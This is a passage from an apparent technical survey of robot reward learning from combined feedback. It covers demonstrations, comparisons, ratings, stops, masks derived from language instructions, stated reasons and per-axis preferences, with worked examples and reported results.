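Combined data made the learned rewards more robust in some new conditions. The researchers kept each reward fixed, changed the environment and trained a new policy. When they made the agent's actions more random in two of the grids, rewards learned from all four kinds of data lost less performance than those learned from a single kind. Changing the lengths of Acrobot's two links gave a similar result. In LunarLander with stronger gravity and wind, demonstrations alone still worked best.

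### When one kind of input is faulty

Baur and colleagues also tested the learner when its model of one kind of input was wrong. They simulated people whose comparisons and demonstrations were almost random, while the learner assumed they were highly reliable. They also added unexpected errors to the ratings, and made people much slower to stop the robot than the learner assumed. The table shows the fraction of the normal score that remained, in the order cliff, sparse reward and traps.

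| Faulty kind | Used alone | Used with three sound kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.79, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.96 |
| Demonstrations | 0.19, 0.10, 0.93 | 0.38, 0.50, 0.77 |
| Ratings | 0.72, 0.51, 0.59 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 |
| Stops | 0.35, 0.22, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.90, 1.05 |

When comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, the other inputs almost fully made up for them, but they did not make up for faulty demonstrations. In the grids with a cliff and a sparse reward, faulty demonstrations did about as much damage as faults in all four kinds of input at once. A likely reason is that one demonstration contains many choices, each of which counts as a preference over every other action. The size of the error in β doesn't explain the damage, since the learner overestimated β by a factor of 100 for demonstrations and 500 for comparisons.

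The desk example shows how quickly such errors add up. The learner starts by giving equal probability to the intended weights and to the alternative that the person cares only about speed. With the stiff arm described earlier, it assumes the wrong choice set, and one demonstration of A lowers the probability of the intended weights from 50 to 6 percent. That probability rises to 34 percent if the person then prefers B to A, and to 93 percent if they also say "keep away from the laptop". But with the same comparison and instruction, it is only 47 percent after two such demonstrations and 5 percent after three.

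### What the product hides

When a learner multiplies probabilities, conflicting inputs partly cancel out. Suppose the person at the desk prefers A to D, which gives odds of 4.8 to 1 for the intended weights, and then says "stay close to the person", which gives odds of 4 to 1 against them. The learner ends up assigning the intended weights a probability of 54 percent, almost where it started. It would choose the same action as a learner that had received hardly any information, although it has two strong pieces of evidence that disagree.

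The learner's final belief doesn't show the disagreement, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other. The disagreement shows in the probability that each candidate gives the data before that comparison. The intended weights give the two inputs together a probability of 12 percent, and the rival weights give them 10 percent. By comparison, the intended weights give 56 percent to the choice of A over D followed by "keep away from the laptop". When every candidate explains the data poorly, the right reward may be missing from the list. Someone with weights of −1, +1 and −2, who likes having the arm nearby but strongly dislikes delay, would give the two conflicting inputs 30 percent of the time. Alternatively, the list may be complete but the model of the person wrong, for instance because the person misunderstood the question. A learner that checks these probabilities could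 ask about the conflict before it acts.

Inputs can also agree because they share a source of error. If a monitor blocks the person's view of the laptop, they may demonstrate a path over it, prefer clips of that path and rate it highly. The product treats these as three independent pieces of evidence. Baur and colleagues' tests can't measure this danger, because their simulated people made a separate random error on each input, even when the researchers corrupted all four kinds together.

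The independence assumption also fails when people can choose which kind of input to give, since someone who switches the robot off has decided against correcting it. Jeon and colleagues model that decision as another Boltzmann choice, with its own β for how carefully the person chooses. When simulated people chose at random and the learner assumed the choice was deliberate, its beliefs became badly distorted and its regret was high. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring the choice if there are signs that the person isn't choosing carefully.

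## Words attached to demonstrations and comparisons

Multiplying probabilities treats a sentence and a demonstration as separate pieces of evidence. But people often talk about the behaviour they are showing or judging. Someone who guides the arm along path B while saying "stay away from the laptop" is explaining why the path bends, so the learner can use the words to interpret the demonstration.

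### Marking which parts of the state matter

Hwang and colleagues developed Masked IRL for an arm carrying a mug. Like Fu and colleagues' network, its reward network takes an instruction as an extra input. Such a network can still fit coincidences in the demonstrations. If the laptop is on the left in most of them, the network may learn to reward moving to the right. Masked IRL therefore also uses the instruction to restrict what the reward can depend on.

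For each demonstration and instruction, a program asks the language model GPT-4o which of the 19 numbers in the state matter. The answer is a mask, a list with a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one unmarked number at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

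$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s}\sum_{j} \big(1 - m^{(j)}\big)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|\Big].$$

Here $m^{(j)}$ is the mask's entry for the $j$th number, $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to that number, and $\ell$ is the instruction. The full loss is the usual maximum-entropy loss for the demonstrations plus λ times this one.

For a linear reward, adding noise to a feature changes the reward by the noise times the feature's weight. The size of this change averages half the size of the weight, so the masking loss pulls the weights of unmarked features towards zero.

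Suppose the mask at the desk leaves out closeness to the person, and training sets that weight to zero and gets the other two right. In the next room, path E then returns −4 and path F −5, so the arm takes E and keeps the coffee away from the person. This person does mind closeness, but zero is much closer to the true weight of −0.5 than the rival's +1. The error would matter in a room where the arm could take four steps, all near the person, or five steps well away. The arm would take the four steps, which the person values at −6, over the five, which the person values at −5.

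In simulation, Hwang and colleagues trained on 40 of the 242 preferences described earlier, fine-tuned on 30 others, and measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL generalised well from five demonstrations per preference. The baseline, which used language only as an input, needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match it.

### When the mask is wrong

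A simpler way to use a mask is to delete the unmarked numbers from the network's input. This works if the mask is right, but the network can never recover a number that the mask wrongly leaves out.

Suppose the mask at the desk leaves out the laptop, and the person demonstrates B. With the laptop weight fixed at zero, the inequality for B over D becomes $w_S \ge 0$, so the learner can't penalise length. The inequality for B over C then requires $2w_P \ge 3w_S$, so it can't penalise closeness to the person either. Leaving out the laptop therefore makes the learner draw the wrong conclusions about both length and closeness.

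The masking loss is less strict because demonstrations can outweigh it. Suppose the learner already knows the other two weights, β is 1, and the loss increases by 0.5 for each point the laptop weight is above or below zero. After one demonstration of B, the best-fitting laptop weight is about −1.5, low enough that the arm takes B. After ten demonstrations, it is about −2.4.

Hwang and colleagues found this difference in their simulations. When they derived the masks from the true preferences, deletion and the masking loss both beat the baseline. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the masking loss still improved results. They suggest that deletion removed numbers that mattered.

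The researchers also tested Masked IRL on a real robot arm. Two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. For each test preference, the researchers picked the recorded trajectory that scored highest under the learned reward and measured its regret. With GPT-4o's masks, Masked IRL's average regret was 44.8 percent lower than the baseline's. With correct masks it was 59.4 percent lower, so errors in GPT-4o's masks reduced the gain.

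This test is better evidence than accuracy on pairs alone because it measures the result of acting on the reward. But the choice was limited to existing trajectories. Tien and colleagues' spinning arm appeared only when a policy could search for new ways to score highly, which this test didn't allow.

### Working out what "stay away" refers to

The instruction "stay away" doesn't name an object, so it is unclear which numbers matter. Hwang and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. They give both trajectories and the instruction to another language model, GPT-5, and ask for a clearer instruction that would explain the difference.

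At the desk, the shortest path is A. The demonstrated path B has three fewer steps above the laptop than A but two more near the person, so "stay away" can only refer to the laptop. The completed instruction, "stay away from the laptop", then explains why the demonstration follows B instead of A.

The researchers tested this on six preferences: being close to or far from the table, the laptop or the human. Some instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). The resolved instructions that GPT-5 returned included the right one 76.4 percent of the time. GPT-5 could return several candidates but averaged only 1.12, so multiple guesses added little to this figure.

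Resolving the instructions also improved the masks. In the table, precision is the share of marked numbers that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the mask marks, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Resolved | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The improvement comes from marking fewer irrelevant numbers as relevant. Recall fell slightly, so the resolved instructions led to a few more of the omissions that make deletion fail. On new preferences, Masked IRL with resolved instructions had a win rate 21.4 percent higher than the baseline with vague ones. That figure is probably optimistic, because the comparison changes both the masking and the wording, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of resolved instructions.

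Comparing a demonstration with the shortest path can also miss one of the person's reasons. Suppose someone dislikes having coffee near them as much as having it above the laptop, with weights of −2, −2 and −1. They demonstrate path C because it returns −9, while A and B both return −10. The shortest path, A, never goes near the person, so comparing C with A shows only that C avoids the laptop. If the learner then sets the person weight to zero, the arm takes B, which returns one point less than C under the person's actual weights. Comparing C with B would have revealed that the person also dislikes having coffee near them.

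### When the language model supplies the meaning

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from the same MIT laboratory as Masked IRL, separates the two roles more strictly, with words determining the list of features and demonstrations determining their weights. Its system, FLEX, shows the person the robot's plan, and the person types a correction. A language model can then add a missing feature, broaden an existing one or remove an irrelevant one. After the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds the laptop, broadens it to all electronics and removes a wooden bowl from the list.

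In seven small grid scenarios that needed different combinations of these edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, on a scale where 0 is the worst trajectory and 1 the best. A method that could only remove features from a long list scored between 0.43 and 1.00, so choosing which features to ignore isn't always enough. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than either of two simpler methods.

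Extending the correction from the laptop to all electronics goes beyond what the person said. It will often be right, and then they won't have to mention their phone later. But if they care about the laptop only because it is borrowed, the arm will make pointless detours around their own phone. The correction doesn't include the person's reason, so the language model's interpretation is a guess.

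The study couldn't show how often such guesses are wrong about individuals, because participants corrected the robot to match preset preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that its reliance on common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. The robot is most likely to substitute common preferences for a person's own when those are unusual, which is also when the person most needs to teach it.

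The strict division of roles also discards information. A listener would infer from "Stay even further away from the laptop" that the current penalty is too small. FLEX uses the sentence only to determine whether the laptop belongs on the list, and estimates the size of the penalty from the demonstrations.

### Giving a reason for a choice

As noted earlier, a preference for path A over path D leaves open whether the person wants more distance from the arm or a quicker delivery. They can settle this by adding "because it keeps away from me". Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, train a reward model on choices with reasons of this kind. (The first author is Minjune Hwang, whereas Minyoung Hwang led the work on Masked IRL.)

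Their method, ReCouPLe, turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, called an embedding, and turns the reason into another embedding, $\psi$. It then splits the trajectory's embedding into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

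The part of the embedding along the reason and the remainder each contribute to the trajectory's reward. Training adjusts the embeddings so that the part along the reason predicts the choice by itself under the Bradley-Terry formula. A strict version also trains the remainder to give both trajectories the same reward. A looser version only trains the part along the reason to account for more of the difference.

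The researchers tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so a reward model could use colour instead of size. For the test, they swapped the colours. Without reasons, a reward model trained on both tasks chose the right trajectory in 60 percent of picking pairs and 82 percent of placing pairs. With the reason "the cube is larger", the strict version of ReCouPLe raised these figures to 82 and 94 percent.

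The effect was larger when the reward model learned from images. In picking, accuracy after the swap was 71 percent with reasons and only 17 percent without them, which shows that the model trained without reasons was mostly following colour. People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With reasons for a quarter of the pairs, accuracy in picking was still 78 percent, compared with 54 percent for a model trained on that task without reasons. But when the researchers trained on four tasks at once, accuracy in pulling was lower with the strict version (86 percent) than without reasons (91 percent).

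A program wrote all of these reasons from the true reward, so every stated reason affected the score. People may give the reason that is easiest to put into words, or mention only one of several. For example, A is 2 points better than D under the intended weights. One point comes from two fewer steps near the person and the other from a shorter path, so the person could truthfully say either "it keeps away from me" or "it's quicker".

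If the person mentions only the distance, a learner that applies the strict rule to the three features concludes that length doesn't matter. With a length weight of zero and the other two weights right, path C has a return of 0 and path B has −1, so the arm takes the long detour and the person loses 2 points. The looser rule would do less harm here, because the two parts of the difference are equal. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues note that their method assumes reasons are reliable.

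The learner can also decide in advance what a comparison should reveal. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient in each question, and setting a coefficient to zero removes that feature from the formula. If people ignore length when comparing A with D, someone with the intended weights chooses A 73 percent of the time, and someone who cares only about speed chooses it 50 percent of the time. Choosing A then favours the intended weights by 1.5 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 in an ordinary comparison. This helps only if people really do ignore the other features. Someone who cares about speed and can't put it aside would still choose A because it is shorter, and the learner would attribute the choice to a preference for distance.

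### Remarks about a single trajectory

A person can often say what they would change about a trajectory without seeing another one. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns from remarks such as "move further from the pan".

The robot first has to learn how such remarks correspond to movements. The training data consist of pairs of trajectories with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first, whether or not anyone would prefer it. Two networks turn the trajectories and the sentence into embeddings in a shared space. If $\phi^A$ and $\phi^B$ are the embeddings of the trajectories and $\psi_l$ is that of the sentence, training minimises

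$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi_l^\top (\phi^B - \phi^A)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is small when the change from the first trajectory to the second points in the same direction as the sentence. "Move further from the pan" thereby becomes a direction in the space, and adding it to a trajectory's embedding gives the embedding of an imagined trajectory that is further from the pan.

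When a user makes the remark, the learner treats it as a preference for the imagined trajectory over the one on screen. It also interprets the correction pragmatically, assuming that the user chose the most useful remark and therefore prefers the imagined trajectory to those that other remarks would have produced. In simulation, learning from both kinds of preference worked better than learning from either alone.

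Suppose the person at the desk watches path A and says "move further from the laptop", and that each remark would change one feature by one step. With β = 1, the probability that this change improves on A is 88 percent under the intended weights and 73 percent under the rival ones. This alone raises the probability of the intended weights from 50 to 55 percent. The person's choice of this remark over "come closer to me" is stronger evidence, because its probability is 92 percent under the intended weights and 50 percent under the rival ones. That choice alone would raise the probability of the intended weights from 50 to 65 percent. No real path differs from A only by having one fewer step above the laptop, so the person could not have shown the learner this preference by choosing between two recordings.

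Yang and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each participant gave 20 remarks and made 20 comparisons, in separate sessions. In a survey afterwards, remarks scored 23.9 percent higher on average than comparisons. Remarks also took 11.3 percent less time, even though participants had to type them, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten participants found remarks time-efficient, while only one said this of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks.

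After every five answers, participants also rated the trajectory that the robot currently ranked highest. Over the whole session these ratings were significantly higher with remarks, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth answers. The setting suited the method well because the training sentences covered speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, and participants were told to care about the pan and the spoon and could choose the speed. The method can't interpret remarks about objects missing from its training data.

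A later journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds a method that uses information gain to choose which trajectory to show, as Bıyık and colleagues did for pairs. With ten new participants, survey scores averaged 8.31 percent higher than with randomly chosen trajectories, but the difference in ratings over the session wasn't statistically significant. With only 32 trajectories and 20 questions, the two methods often had to show the same trajectories.

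Each remark in this work concerns one feature and gives a direction, but people often talk less precisely. Hirota and colleagues leave sentences like "Be careful around that stove" to future work. Masked IRL could compare such a sentence with the person's demonstration, but the person gives no demonstration in Hirota and colleagues' setup.

### Letting people name what they are judging

It can be hard to say which of two trajectories is better overall when each is better in a different way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put toast on a plate. In one video it holds the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses a spatula but drops the toast. The paper's method lets people name the qualities they want to judge, such as hygiene or speed, and choose the better video separately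 for each of these "axes".

One reward model covers all the axes. It takes the name of an axis $l$ and a video, and predicts the person's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid l) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_i \mid l) - r(\tau_j \mid l)\big).$$

The model starts from a pretrained network that handles images and text, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar requests. It computes the score $r(\tau \mid l)$ by scoring each moment of the video together with everything before it, then adding up these scores.

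The method trains a policy to imitate all the recorded trajectories, good and bad, using each trajectory's score on every axis as an input. It doesn't add these scores into one reward. At run time, a person enters the scores they want, and the policy produces actions like those in trajectories with similar scores. The robot's new attempts then provide videos for another round of judgements.

Torne and colleagues tested this in four tasks on a real robot arm, running each method 20 times. The third column of the table shows a baseline that imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. The fourth shows a method that trains the policy in the same way as the new method, but uses answers to a single question about overall quality. The total number of answers is roughly the same.

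| Task | Imitating demonstrations | Adding successful attempts | Overall preferences | Separate axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 68% | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 15% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a given bowl | 33% | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 34% | 75% |

Comparing videos on separate axes beat the next-best method by 38 percentage points on average. The comparison with overall preferences is the most informative, because the question differs but the policy training is the same. People also gave each answer about 1.85 times as fast when they judged several axes per pair of videos, since they didn't have to watch new videos for each answer.

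Results on two simulated tasks were more mixed. In one, the robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order. It succeeded 84 percent of the time with separate axes and 79 percent with a similar number of overall preferences, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. In the other, it had to put a nut on the right-hand peg. The recordings showed fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy trained on separate axes combined speed with the correct peg, reaching it in about 253 time steps, compared with about 392 for the policy trained on overall preferences.

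The same policy could also switch to the left peg when the researchers changed the scores they asked for. Policies trained on overall preferences were slower but also succeeded on the left peg in at least 96 percent of trials, although Torne and colleagues present the switch as something the other methods couldn't do.

People named their own axes in only one of the four real tasks, the toast task. They made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs of videos and used 41 labels, many of them synonyms, while the policy used five axes. In the other three tasks, the researchers chose the axes in advance. The results are therefore good evidence for asking separate questions, but weaker evidence for letting people invent the axes.

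Keeping the axes separate also postpones the decision of how to weigh them, which an overall preference would have settled. At the desk, someone comparing B with C would say that C is better for keeping away from them and B is better for speed, whichever path they prefer overall. To run the policy, somebody has to choose a target score for each axis, and Torne and colleagues list this choice among their method's open problems. Asking for the top score on every axis doesn't avoid the choice, because no path at the desk is both as short as A and as clear of the laptop as B, and the person hasn't said which matters more.

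Answers about all three axes would show that the person dislikes steps above the laptop, steps near them and long paths. Those three signs leave an eighth of the ball of possible weights, or about 13 percent. This is less than the 17 percent left by a demonstration of B, and it excludes the rival weights. But the remaining region still includes some weights that favor B over C and some that favor C over B. One overall preference for B over C would rule out the latter and leave 8 percent of the ball.
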